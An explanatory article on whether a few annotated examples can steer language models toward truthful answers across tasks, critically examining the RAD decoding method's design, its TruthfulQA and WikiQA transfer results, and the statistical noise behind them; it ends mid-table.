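# Whether a few annotated examples can steer a language model toward truth on other tasks

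## What does it mean to steer a model toward truth with a few examples?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce fluent statements that are false. Steering techniques change what a trained model writes, at a small fraction of the cost of training it. Steering a model toward truth often requires only a short list of questions with answers marked as true, sometimes alongside answers marked as false. This list, called a reference set, may hold ten entries or several hundred. It is unsettled whether a reference set drawn from one kind of task also makes a model more truthful on other kinds. If it does, an afternoon of annotation could make a model more reliable in general. Otherwise, every new use needs its own examples, and a better score on the original task is little evidence of improvement on others.

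### From text to the next word

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This training rewards the model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not they were right. To answer a question, the model takes the question as input, picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

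To choose each token, a language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit. Because it involves no random draw, it is a convenient unsteered baseline. When the top two tokens have almost equal logits, a small change to the logits can reverse the choice, which then affects all the text that follows.

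A language model computes its logits through a series of layers. At each layer, it holds a vector, called an activation, for every token of the text so far. This vector contains several thousand numbers in a mid-sized model, and each layer adds its own contribution to it. Apart from a rescaling step, the logit of a token t is u(t) · r + b(t), where r is the last activation, u(t) is a fixed vector for that token, and b(t) is a constant that may be zero. Adding a vector v to r therefore changes the logit of each token t in the vocabulary by u(t) · v. When researchers add v at an earlier layer, the remaining layers process the change first, so its effect on the output is harder to predict.

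### Three reasons for a false answer

Sometimes the model lacks the fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of their first author and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, so it can't learn a date that is absent from its training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, calculated that, in an idealised case, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training text. Models make few errors on the capitals of countries, which recur constantly in that text.

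In other cases the model has learned the fact but repeats a popular falsehood. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if a model is likely to give it because people often write it. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest of four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Larger models were generally less truthful in the paper's tests, although they usually do better on other tasks. This is what one would expect if models learn human errors along with facts.

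Misconceptions seem to be one case of a broader failure to recall stored facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it given the passage before it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it in both directions (for example, from a band to the club where it first played, and from the club to the band). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models of the time, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% when they did not reason before answering.

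A model may also guess when it should say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to scoring, since most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can only help. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in the logits of ten models. They took the highest logit among tokens that open an abstention, such as the start of "I don't know", and subtracted it from the highest logit among all other tokens. The difference was positive, meaning that the model was about to answer, for 27% of unanswerable questions on average. It still helped to distinguish the two kinds of question, because a random answerable question scored higher than a random unanswerable one about 81% of the time.

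The reasons overlap. The model invented the birthday because it lacked the correct date and guessed anyway. Steering could fix only the guessing, by replacing the false date with "I don't know."

### What a handful of examples could supply

Ten annotated answers can show a model how to answer other questions, such as by keeping to the literal facts, not repeating proverbs, and admitting when the answer is unknown. They can't supply the facts for thousands of those questions. The examples might therefore change which answer the model gives when it could already write several, but they should help very little if it never stored the relevant fact.

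*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that fits this expectation well. The researchers asked three models each question six times. They counted a model as having a fact if all six answers were right and as lacking it if all six were wrong. They then altered the prompts to provoke mistakes on facts the model had. Adding one sentence that asked for factual and precise answers fixed 9–51% of the mistakes on stored facts and 0.8–3.2% of the mistakes on missing ones. This supports reference sets only indirectly, because the added sentence was an instruction without examples and the researchers had provoked the mistakes on stored facts themselves.

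*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions that a model answered correctly before specialised training and incorrectly after it. With four worked examples in the prompt, the model answered 90% of them correctly again. However, about 77% of the failures involved format or length, such as an answer buried in a long reply. Much of the improvement probably came from showing the model the expected form of an answer, and the same may be true in other cases where a few good examples raise a model's score.

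In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models only the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. On answers longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. It corrected about two-thirds of the errors where the right first token already ranked second to fifth, and under a third of those where it ranked below the top thousand. A modest change to the token scores could therefore matter a good deal, provided it favours the right token. But Sok and colleagues took that token from the answer key, and the models rarely found a good opening when they had to search for one without it.

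Misconceptions may also be hard to correct. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear when the question is reworded from errors that recur whatever the wording. Lin and colleagues paraphrased their misconception questions and found that truthfulness scores barely moved, so these misconceptions are closer to the recurring kind, at least in models of that generation. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes models that give a wrong answer with high certainty although they can produce the right one elsewhere. In such cases the model favors the wrong answer too strongly for a small push to change it.

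Steering seems to work most easily on wrong answers the model is unsure of. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) collected one greedy answer and five randomly sampled ones for each of 4,000 factual questions. They called an error uncertain if no attempt was right and the wrong greedy answer recurred in at most two of the five samples, and confident if it recurred in at least four. Pushing the activations toward "unknown" raised abstention by 18–44 percentage points on uncertain errors and by 2–5 points on confident ones. When at least one sample had contained the right answer, the push rarely led the model to give it. This is unsurprising for a push toward "unknown", but it means that a model can abstain more without being right more often.

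### TruthfulQA and its two measures

Most of the reference sets in this literature come from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Lin and colleagues built around imitative falsehoods. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. When asked "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?", GPT-3 warned of arthritis, but the reference answer is that nothing in particular happens. Lin and colleagues wrote 437 of the questions by testing candidates on GPT-3 and discarding those it reliably got right. They used that experience to write the other 380, which they did not test. Each question comes with several true answers, several false ones and a source, so the benchmark can also supply labelled examples of truth and falsehood. Lin and colleagues intended it for testing models that had seen none of its questions, and suspected that if a model had been shown some of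 them, its score would overstate its truthfulness elsewhere.

TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so declining to answer or stating an irrelevant truth also counts. A model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would score 100% on truthfulness. The paper therefore also measures whether answers are informative, meaning that they reduce the uncertainty raised by the question. With the prompt that made it most truthful, the largest GPT-3 gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions and informative answers to 63%. The human baseline for truthfulness was 94%.

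Many steering studies multiply the truthful rate by the informative rate to get a score called T*I. For that GPT-3 run, the score would be 0.58 × 0.63, or about 37%. This score can differ from the share of answers that are both truthful and informative, which was 21% in that run.

### Four places where examples can act

Examples can change the token scores (logits) that a model computes in its last step. *Retrieval-augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2025) uses a method called RAD, which adds logits recorded from a few true answers to the model's own.

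A researcher can also steer a model by changing its internal activations. The simplest method is to run true and false answers through the model, average the activations of each group and subtract the false average from the true one to get a steering vector. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes pushes its answers in the same direction, whatever the question.

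Steering through the prompt requires no access to the model's internals. The user pastes the annotated answers in front of the new question, and the model continues a text in which the previous answers were careful. A developer can also change the weights, the stored numbers that training adjusts, by briefly training the model further on the reference set. The change persists for all later questions, without any examples in the prompt.

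These methods differ in how closely they tie the steering to the wording of the original examples. Logits recorded from an answer about knuckles favour particular words. A steering vector averages over many answers, so the topics may cancel out and leave something more general, or the average may capture a style that has little to do with truth. It isn't obvious in advance which method should transfer best to other tasks.

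### A ladder of transfer

Call the task that supplied the reference set the source task, and the task on which someone tests the steered model the target task. A test is in-task when the two are the same and cross-task when they differ. "Carrying over" can mean quite different distances:

1. New questions from the same dataset, for instance myths about health after examples with myths about law.
2. Another question-answering dataset, such as ordinary trivia, where the questions are still short but few of them turn on a myth.
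3. Another kind of output. A biography makes dozens of claims in a row, and in a summary the standard is agreement with the source document.
4. Another kind of untruth, such as flattery, where the model endorses a user's mistaken opinion. The pull toward falsehood now comes from the user, and the model may have the facts straight.

Only the lowest level of transfer is within a single task. For example, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) fitted a direction in activation space to 200 TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 617. Going from a strong push against the direction to an equally strong push along it changed the result by 9.1 percentage points, while a random direction made no significant difference. The 9.1 points include any damage done by the backward push, so they don't measure the gain over leaving the model alone. A direction learned from some questions can therefore affect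 answers to others, but all 817 questions have the same authors, the same format and the same kind of trap.

The mix of reasons for error changes from task to task. A reference set of debunked myths addresses misconceptions, but a trivia dataset full of obscure names and dates will produce more errors from missing facts. For those errors, the most the examples could teach a model is to be ready to abstain. Lin and colleagues expected some transfer from their benchmark but warned that a good score on it does not show equal truthfulness on other kinds of task. They noted that it leaves out long texts and extended conversations.

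### Detecting falsehood and causing truth

Much of the evidence cited for transfer concerns detecting truth rather than steering a model toward it. Researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and sorts true statements from false ones. A probe can succeed without affecting what the model writes. *Representation Without Control* (2026) makes the general point that a variable may be readable from the activations and still have no causal connection to the output.

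Sorting true answers from false ones and steering a model toward truth can call for different directions. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, which vary independently. On average, true answers exceed false ones by 1 on the first number and by 0.5 on the second, a difference of (1, 0.5). Within each group, the first number has a variance of 10 and the second has a variance of 0.1. The best linear classifier divides each difference by its variance and gets (0.1, 5), so it relies almost entirely on the second number. That direction is right for sorting answers, but adding a large multiple of it would move an activation to a region where neither true nor false answers normally lie. Adding (1, 0.5) instead moves a typical false answer's activation to where the true ones are.

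Sadeghi and Becker tested this in three real models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a series of directions ranging from that of a classifier of this type to the plain difference of averages, and compared them at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for detection was. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. A probe that learns from one dataset and still works on another therefore shows that the model's activations hold usable information about truth in both datasets. Testing whether steering along the same direction makes the answers truer requires a separate experiment, in which the model writes answers and someone checks them.

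## How can ten annotated answers change the next word a model writes?

To use RAD, Nguyen and colleagues at Deakin University first record the model's logits at each point in a few true answers. When the model later reaches a similar-looking stretch of text in a new answer, RAD looks up the recorded logits and adds them to the current ones. This addition is RAD's only effect, and the model still writes the answer in a single pass.

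### Building the lookup table

RAD builds its lookup table, or grounding space, from the verified answers in the reference set. It moves through each answer one token at a time and stores two things at every position i:

- a key, e(i), which is a vector that summarises the eight tokens just before that position. A sentence embedder, a small separate model that gives similar texts similar vectors, computes it.
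- a value, l(i), which is the full list of logits that the main model computes for the next token after reading the answer up to that point.

Each eight-token window starts one token after the previous one, so a short reference set produces many entries. Ten TruthfulQA answers gave 313 entries, and a hundred gave 3,755.

The value holds the model's own next-token logits, and the token they rank first can differ from the one in the verified answer. If a true answer about knuckles continues with "nothing" where the model would have written "arthritis", the stored logits still rank "arthritis" first. The annotation therefore determines only which text the model reads while RAD records its logits. A true beginning probably makes a true continuation more likely, but the table doesn't record which continuation was right.

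### Choosing the next token

While the model writes a new answer, RAD repeats four steps for every token:

1. Embed the last eight tokens of the text so far.
2. Compute the cosine similarity s(i) between this vector and each key. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Keep the entries whose similarity exceeds a threshold τ, normally 0.7.
3. Average the logits of those entries, weighted by similarity. For each token t, the average is a(t) = Σ s(i) · l(i, t) / Σ s(i).
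4. Add a fraction α of the average to the model's own logits, final(t) = base(t) + α · a(t), with α = 0.5, and pick the token with the highest total.

If no entry passes the threshold, RAD adds zero and the step is ordinary greedy decoding.

The similarity weights make little difference. Every similarity that passes the threshold lies between 0.7 and 1, so an identical window counts at most 1.43 times as much as one that barely qualifies. The model's confidence when RAD recorded the logits can matter far more. If nine windows favour token A over token B by 2 points each and a tenth favours B by 25, an equal-weight average favours B by 0.7. *GRAD* (2025), a related method that looks up its added scores by the last token alone, rescales those scores before adding them, but RAD does not.

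The first version of the method, CAAD, had a threshold called γ but still used the ten nearest windows every time, however dissimilar they were. It weighted them with a softmax over their plain cosine similarities, so a window with a similarity of 0.2 got 45% of the weight of an identical one. A small reference set will often lack ten good matches, so the change to τ seems sensible because it lets the method do nothing when the set contains nothing similar.

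### One digit in a date

Nguyen and colleagues work through an example from WikiQA, a 2015 dataset of questions with answers from Wikipedia. The question is when "ms .drgs" went into effect. MS-DRGs are groups of hospital stays that Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, uses to set payments. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, answered October 1, 2023.

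The error depends on one digit. This model splits numbers into single digits, so the eight-token window just before that digit covers only "on October 1, 20". The closest match in the lookup table is "August 23, 20", with a similarity of 0.76.

| Next digit | Model's own logit | Retrieved logit | Own plus half of retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2" | 33.4 | 19.5 | 43.15 |
| "0" | 32.4 | 44.8 | 54.8 |

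RAD picks "0". (The paper prints 55.2 for the last total, which doesn't follow from its other numbers but leads to the same choice.) Once the "0" is added, no stored window resembles the text, so the model chooses the next digit, "8", by itself, and the answer becomes October 1, 2008.

The retrieved text contains no information about Medicare. It comes from an answer about a different event on a 23 August, and its only effect is to make a year starting with 200 much more likely. The model then generated the rest. This resembles Sok and colleagues' experiment with correct first tokens, except that RAD took the token from an unrelated date.

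The paper marks 2008 as correct, but the right year is 2007. Medicare adopted the new groups for fiscal year 2008, and the changes applied to discharges from October 1, 2007, according to the official record from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare (*IPPS Annual Proposed and Final Rules, and Relevant Correction Notices*, 2007). The mistake probably comes from confusing the fiscal year with the calendar year. RAD moved the answer from sixteen years off to one year off, and the evaluation counted this as a false answer turned true.

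The same added scores could also make a correct answer wrong. Suppose a user asks about something that did happen on October 1, 2023. The last eight tokens are the same, so RAD retrieves the same window and adds the same scores, which favour "0" by 25.3 points, or 12.65 after halving. The model would write "2" only if "2" already led by more than 12.65 points, which means the model gave it over 300,000 times the probability of "0". If the model put 99.999% on "2" and the rest on "0", "2" would lead by only 11.5 points, and RAD would still change the output to "0".

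More reference answers would dilute the effect of any one date, but they might all be biased in the same direction. WikiQA is from 2015, so its answers can contain hardly any years in the 2020s, and dates from it will push the model to follow almost every "20" with a 0 or a 1. That suits other WikiQA questions, which are just as old, but it would cause systematic errors on a target task about recent events.

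### When the added scores change nothing

If the retrieved average equals the model's own logits, the total is 1.5 times the original for every token. The gaps between logits grow by half, but their order stays the same, so greedy decoding picks the same token as before. It also picks the same token whenever the two lists have the same top token, since a token that is highest in both is also highest in the sum.

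RAD can therefore change a word only if the retrieved logits rank another candidate above the model's choice. With α = 0.5, that candidate's lead in the retrieved logits must be more than twice the gap by which it trails in the model's own logits. In the date example, "0" trailed by 1.0 in the model's logits and led by 25.3 in the retrieved logits.

This is in tension with Nguyen and colleagues' hypothesis that similar contexts produce similar next-token distributions because nearby words strongly influence a model's predictions. If that were always so, RAD would never change anything. The retrieved logits come from the same model, so where two windows match, any difference in the logits must come from text outside the windows, such as the question or the earlier part of the answer. In effect, RAD weakens the influence of the current question and strengthens tendencies the model showed in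 other contexts. That could help when the question tends to elicit a false answer, as TruthfulQA's questions do, but it should hurt accuracy when the right word depends on exactly what the user asked, as the year of an event does.

To see which tokens RAD changes, Nguyen and colleagues sorted the tokens of TruthfulQA answers by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it is confident. RAD changed about 0% of tokens in the two most confident quarters and 37% in the least confident quarter. The paper's explanation is that the added scores are bounded, so they can reverse only uncertain choices. But adding 12.65 points to a token's score is enough to reverse nearly any choice.

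A likelier explanation is that the model is usually most confident about tokens that nearby text makes obvious, such as the second half of a stock phrase. The retrieved logits would also be high for those tokens. If this is right, a fact the model knows well but that follows a common phrase is much less protected than the measurement suggests. TruthfulQA also has more questions about misconceptions than about names and dates.

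### An older method that stores the right token

RAD adapts an idea from *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019). That paper's method, kNN-LM, also looks up similar contexts while the model writes. Each entry pairs a key, which is an internal activation of the model, with a value, which is the token that came next in the stored text. For each new token, kNN-LM finds the 1,024 nearest entries, gives closer ones more weight, and turns their next tokens into a probability distribution. It then mixes this distribution with the model's own: p(t) = λ · p_neighbours(t) + (1 − λ) · p_model(t).

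kNN-LM stores the token that actually came next in its source text, so it can supply facts that the model lacks. Khandelwal and colleagues found that it helped most with rare patterns, including names, factual statements and near-duplicate sentences. RAD stores much more detail about each position, with a score for every token in the vocabulary, but those scores all come from the model.

The two ways of combining scores also behave differently when the model is confident. Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so a very lopsided set of retrieved scores can override the model's choice. Mixing probabilities limits how much the retrieved scores can change. With λ = 0.25, the best value for Wikipedia text, even unanimous neighbours can't reverse the model's preference for one candidate over another if the gap is more than a third of the total probability. In the date example, if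 "2" and "0" were the only serious candidates, the model would give "2" about 73% and "0" about 27%. Neighbours that all pointed to "0" would raise it only to 45%, so the answer would remain 2023.

Khandelwal and colleagues designed their method for very large tables. Their main one had 103 million entries, and performance was still improving at about 3 billion. They also found that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted books badly, with a perplexity of 34.84 (lower is better), and that adding a table built from other books cut this to 20.47. RAD's cross-task claim is more ambitious, because that table came from the target domain, while RAD needs entries from one task to help with another.

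Nguyen and colleagues used kNN-LM as a baseline, and RAD usually scored higher. Both methods used the same 100 reference answers, which is fair in one sense, but these conditions were far from those kNN-LM was built for. At every step, it still retrieved 1,024 neighbours, more than a quarter of the TruthfulQA table. Khandelwal and colleagues had found that eight neighbours were enough for a record result, so a smaller number would have been natural to try. Nguyen and colleagues also set λ to 0.5 without tuning and replaced the model's activations with sentence embeddings of all the preceding text. RAD's advantage is therefore weak evidence about which design is better in general.

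### Settings and costs

Nguyen and colleagues varied the window size, τ and α one at a time on TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-7B. The scores below are T*I.

| Setting | T*I (%) |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no steering | 52.3 |
| Standard settings: 8 tokens, τ = 0.7, α = 0.5 | 54.6 |
| Shorter window | 53.3 |
| Longer window | 54.1 |
| Window of all preceding tokens | 53.3 |
| τ = 0.1 | 53.8 |
| τ = 0.8 | 54.3 |
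| τ = 0.9 | 52.6 |
| α = 1 | 50.2 |

The weight α had the clearest effect. Values below 0.5 gave smaller gains, and at α = 1, where the retrieved scores count as much as the model's own, the model did worse than with no steering. Window size mattered less. The paper suggests that short windows carry too little meaning and very long ones rarely have a match. The choice of embedder hardly mattered, as three of different sizes gave T*I scores within about half a point of each other.

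These differences are small for a test of 417 questions. The standard settings raised the truthful rate from 58.8% to 60.5%, or about seven more truthful answers. The best score in the sweep is also the paper's main result for this model, so the researchers seem to have compared settings on the final test questions. Doing so tends to inflate the best score.

Another of the paper's experiments gives a sense of how noisy the scores are. RAD's T*I was 54.0 when it used only windows with a similarity of exactly 1, and 52.6 at τ = 0.9, which adds some near-matches. If these differences were not due to chance, near-matches above 0.9 would have to lower the score while looser ones between 0.7 and 0.9 raised it. That is possible, but chance seems more likely, in which case a gap of a point or so between two rows of the table means little.

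The table for 100 TruthfulQA answers took up 12 GB, and tables for other datasets ranged from 3 GB for WikiQA to 24 GB for summaries. The paper describes this as "within a few GB", which understates the larger sizes. A more compact file should be possible. Qwen2.5-7B has a vocabulary of roughly 152,000 tokens, so 3,755 lists of logits at four bytes per number need about 2.3 GB.

Building the table took under 30 minutes for most datasets on a single high-end graphics processor. Lookups added 4.6–4.9 milliseconds per token, or about a quarter of a second for a 50-token answer. The keys would work with any model, but the logits are specific to the model that produced them, so a developer who switches models has to rebuild the table. RAD also needs the complete logits at every step, so it can't work with chatbots that return only text.

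### What could carry over to another task

RAD is least likely to transfer new facts, because the logits it stores come from the model being steered. It can still bring out a fact the model already has. When asked "What is a google in math?", Qwen2.5-7B answered that people use the word for looking things up online. With RAD, it answered that a googol is a 1 followed by 100 zeros. That definition must have come from the model's own memory.

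Phrasing is a better candidate. A reference set of debunked myths will contain many denials, such as "there is no evidence that". When the model writes something similar on another task, RAD favours the words the model predicted would come next in those answers. This could keep a cautious answer cautious, but it could also make the model deny something true, because the lookup covers only the last eight tokens and not the claim under discussion. The preference for certain years in the date example also depends only on nearby words, and it would transfer to any text with dates, whether it helps or hurts accuracy.

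Exact repetition seems to matter on TruthfulQA, where T*I was 54.0 with only identical windows, 53.2 with only non-identical ones, and 52.3 with greedy decoding. But the evidence is mixed, because non-identical windows did better on WikiQA, scoring 70.0 against 69.4 for identical ones, and the gaps are within the likely noise. If repeated wording accounts for much of the gain on TruthfulQA, less of that gain should carry over to other tasks, because answers in one dataset share phrases that answers elsewhere may never use.

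At the lowest threshold, τ = 0.1, RAD averages over many windows that have little to do with the current text, so the added scores come closer to a fixed preference for certain tokens. T*I still rose by 1.5 points. About three-quarters of this came from informativeness, which rose from 89.0% to 90.9%, while the truthful rate rose from 58.8% to 59.2%. A general style of answering might therefore carry over easily to other short questions. The gain in truthfulness, if real, depended more on finding matching windows. On a target task with very different wording, few windows would pass the usual threshold of 0.7, so RAD would mostly leave the model's answers unchanged.

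## Did this method's gains carry over to other tasks?

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that RAD "generalizes across tasks". They tested each version of their method in one cross-task experiment, using 100 reference answers from one task and testing the model on another. The figure of ten comes from tests within a single task, so they did not test transfer from ten answers. The cross-task tables compare the method only with other techniques, not with greedy decoding, but the same papers report greedy scores elsewhere, so the gains over no steering are easy to calculate.

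### Gains on the source task

With 100 references from the dataset being tested, RAD raised T*I over greedy decoding by 2.2–5.0 points on TruthfulQA, 1.1–1.8 on WikiQA and 0.9–3.0 on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions such as writing a spreadsheet formula. T*I rose on all three datasets for each of the four small open models tested (two sizes of Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B), which is the best evidence that RAD has some real effect.

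The gain of two points on TruthfulQA is small by the standards of this literature. *Listen to the Layers* (2026) reports a gain of 12.39 points over greedy decoding on the same benchmark for Llama-3-8b, using a method that exploits disagreement between the model's layers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because they come from different models, and the layer method was not the best choice for some Qwen2.5 models. Still, the difference suggests that a two-point gain leaves a lot of room for improvement.

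With only ten references, RAD improved TruthfulQA scores by 1.3 points for both Qwen models, 0.2 for Mistral and 2.4 for Gemma. Mistral's truthful rate fell from 60.7% to 60.4%, but a rise in informativeness offset the drop.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested RAD on dialogue and summaries from HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, and took the results as confirmation that RAD works well on tasks other than question answering. According to their appendix, each benchmark had its own lookup table, built from the first 100 items of its own training data, so the HaluEval results are in-task. They help show whether the table can be rebuilt for another kind of output, but not whether a table of short answers would help with dialogue or summaries.

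The gains are also uneven. In dialogue, the share of hallucinated replies fell from 33.7% to 27.9% for Qwen2.5-3B but by no more than one percentage point for the other three models. In summarisation, the share of hallucinated summaries fell from 7.0% to 6.2% for Qwen2.5-3B, stayed at 0.4% for Gemma and rose from 18.3% to 19.2% for Mistral. For Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 2.2% to 2.0%, a difference of one summary out of 500.

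### From myths to biographies

CAAD, the first version, had the more ambitious transfer test. It used TruthfulQA answers as references to steer three sizes of Qwen2.5 as they wrote biographies. A repeat of the test used biographies as references instead. The scores are T*I, with the change from greedy decoding in brackets.

| Model | Greedy | Biography references | TruthfulQA references |
|---|---|---|---|
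| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.2 | 29.5 (+1.3) | 29.9 (+1.7) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.8 | 35.1 (+1.3) | 35.1 (+1.3) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 44.3 | 45.2 (+0.9) | 44.3 (0.0) |

The average gain was 1.2 points with biographies and 1.0 with TruthfulQA answers. At face value, most of the gain carried over to a different kind of output.

The near-tie is odd if the method works by finding similar contexts. Biographies share many stock phrases about births, careers and awards, so a table of biographies should contain far better matches than a table of debunked myths. One possible explanation is that CAAD used even dissimilar windows, so both tables may mainly have made certain wording more likely overall. Another is that all of these differences are due to chance. Neither explanation requires the model to have learned anything about truth from the myths.

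The revised paper drops this experiment. It lists biographies scored claim by claim as future work and notes that errors may build up differently in long texts. Research on the older lookup method that RAD adapts gives some reason for caution. *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (Wang, 2023) found that retrieval considerably improved predictions for a minority of tokens but made most of the others slightly worse, which cancelled the benefit over a long text. The retrieved predictions also grew more uncertain faster than the model's own, probably because the lookups increasingly depended on text the model had written. RAD's lookups also depend on text the model has written. Its similarity threshold might limit the damage, but nobody has tested this on long outputs.

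### Between TruthfulQA and WikiQA

Nguyen and colleagues tested RAD across two question-answering datasets, steering the models on TruthfulQA with reference answers from WikiQA, and on WikiQA with reference answers from TruthfulQA. These tasks are more alike than myths and biographies, since both datasets consist of short questions and both prompts asked for one or two sentences. The table gives the change in T*I from greedy decoding, in points.

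| Model | TruthfulQA, own references | TruthfulQA, WikiQA references | WikiQA, own references | WikiQA, TruthfulQA references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.2 | +1.1 | +1.1 | −2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +2.3 | +0.4 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Mistral-7B | +2.2 | +1.3 | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +5.0 | +3.8 | +1.8 | +0.9 |
| Average | +2.9 | +1.7 | +1.3 | +0.3 |

When the references changed, the method kept a little over half of its average gain on TruthfulQA and about a quarter of its gain on WikiQA. The true share on TruthfulQA could be higher, because the method appears to have been tuned on that benchmark's test questions, which probably inflated the in-task gain.

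The paper reports that RAD had the highest T*I in six of eight cross-task comparisons, which is correct if a tie counts. In one of the other two, Qwen2.5-3B scored 48.4 on WikiQA using RAD with TruthfulQA references, below the 50.4 it scored with greedy decoding and no steering. The published table shows only that RAD came third in that comparison, behind kNN-LM and DoLa, which contrasts the scores of later and earlier layers.

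The truthful rate on its own shows even less transfer to WikiQA. With the TruthfulQA references, Qwen2.5-3B gave about 13 fewer truthful answers out of 633, while the other three models gave 1, 9 and 5 more. The net gain was two truthful answers out of 2,532, compared with about 22 with WikiQA's own references. This fits the suspicion that many WikiQA errors come from missing facts.

On TruthfulQA, the WikiQA references added about 9 truthful answers for Qwen2.5-3B, none for Qwen2.5-7B, 5 for Mistral and 17 or 18 for Gemma, out of 417 for each model. More than half of the additional truthful answers came from Gemma. Qwen2.5-7B's T*I score rose by 0.4 only because its answers were more informative.

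Gemma also improved under methods that use no annotated answers. One such baseline, instructive decoding, contrasts the model's logits with those it computes when told to answer wrongly. It raised Gemma's T*I by 3.5 points on TruthfulQA and 1.0 on WikiQA, almost exactly what RAD achieved with references from the other task. Gemma's greedy answers may be easy to improve, so its large cross-task gain may not depend on what the references contain. But on TruthfulQA, instructive decoding lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score by 3.6 points, while RAD with WikiQA references raised the scores of all four models.

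### Could chance explain the differences?

If a model answers a share p of n questions truthfully, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For Qwen2.5-7B, this is about 2.4 points on the 417 TruthfulQA questions and 1.7 on the 633 WikiQA questions. The rate would typically vary by about this much across new sets of similar questions. The difference between two methods tested on separate sets of questions would have a larger standard error, about 3.4 points for TruthfulQA and 2.4 for WikiQA. The largest cross-task change in the truthful rate, Gemma's 4.2 points, would then be unremarkable.

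That calculation is too pessimistic for this experiment, because the steered and unsteered models answered the same questions. Many questions are so easy that both models get them right, or so hard that both get them wrong. These don't contribute to the difference, so a paired test leaves them out. Suppose steering turned b answers from false to true and c from true to false. If steering had no real effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and b and c would typically differ by about √(b + c).

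The same net gain can therefore be convincing evidence of improvement or almost none, depending on how many answers changed. In-task, RAD gave Qwen2.5-7B about seven more truthful answers on TruthfulQA. If it corrected eight answers and spoiled one, a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. If it corrected 40 and spoiled 33, a fair coin would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. Gemma's cross-task gain on TruthfulQA would pass the usual 5% significance threshold only if fewer than about 80 of the 417 verdicts changed.

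Nguyen and colleagues don't report b, c or any error bars. The number of changed verdicts could well be large, because RAD altered at least 9% of the tokens in Qwen2.5-7B's TruthfulQA output, or around three in a 30-token answer, and changing a single token can change the rest of the answer. The researchers must already have both sets of judged answers, so they could count the changed verdicts without running the models again.

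Seven of RAD's eight cross-task changes in T*I were positive, which offers some support for the gains carrying over. If the changes were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, at least seven would be positive only 3.5% of the time. But they aren't independent, because they share two sets of questions and two reference sets, and two of the models belong to the same family. The results make a small average benefit plausible, but they don't show that it exists for any particular model and task. Each source task also supplied only its first 100 answers, so it is unknown whether a different 100 would have had the same effect.

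A discrepancy in the first version suggests a further source of noise. CAAD's threshold, γ, was meant to drop any of the ten retrieved windows whose softmax weight was too small. Cosine similarity can't be below −1 or above 1, so the smallest possible weight belongs to a window with similarity −1 among nine with similarity 1:

e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + 9e) ≈ 0.0148

A cutoff of 0.01 can therefore never remove anything, so γ = 0 and γ = 0.01 should give identical output, but the reported scores are 40.5 and 42.5. Perhaps the automated judge gave different verdicts on the same answers, or the code didn't follow the published formula. If the judge was the cause, two points is a reasonable estimate of how much a score can vary with no change in method, and only one of RAD's eight cross-task changes is larger than that. RAD no longer uses γ, so this isn't direct evidence about its scores, but the revised paper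 doesn't report repeated runs that would show how much they vary.

### How much depends on identical wording?

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much of RAD's gain comes from exact matches by restricting it first to identical windows and then to non-identical ones, using in-task references and Qwen2.5-7B. The first three rows show T*I (higher is better), and the last two show the hallucination rate (lower is better).

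| Task | Greedy | Identical only | Non-identical only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 52.3 | 54.0 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| WikiQA | 68.7 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
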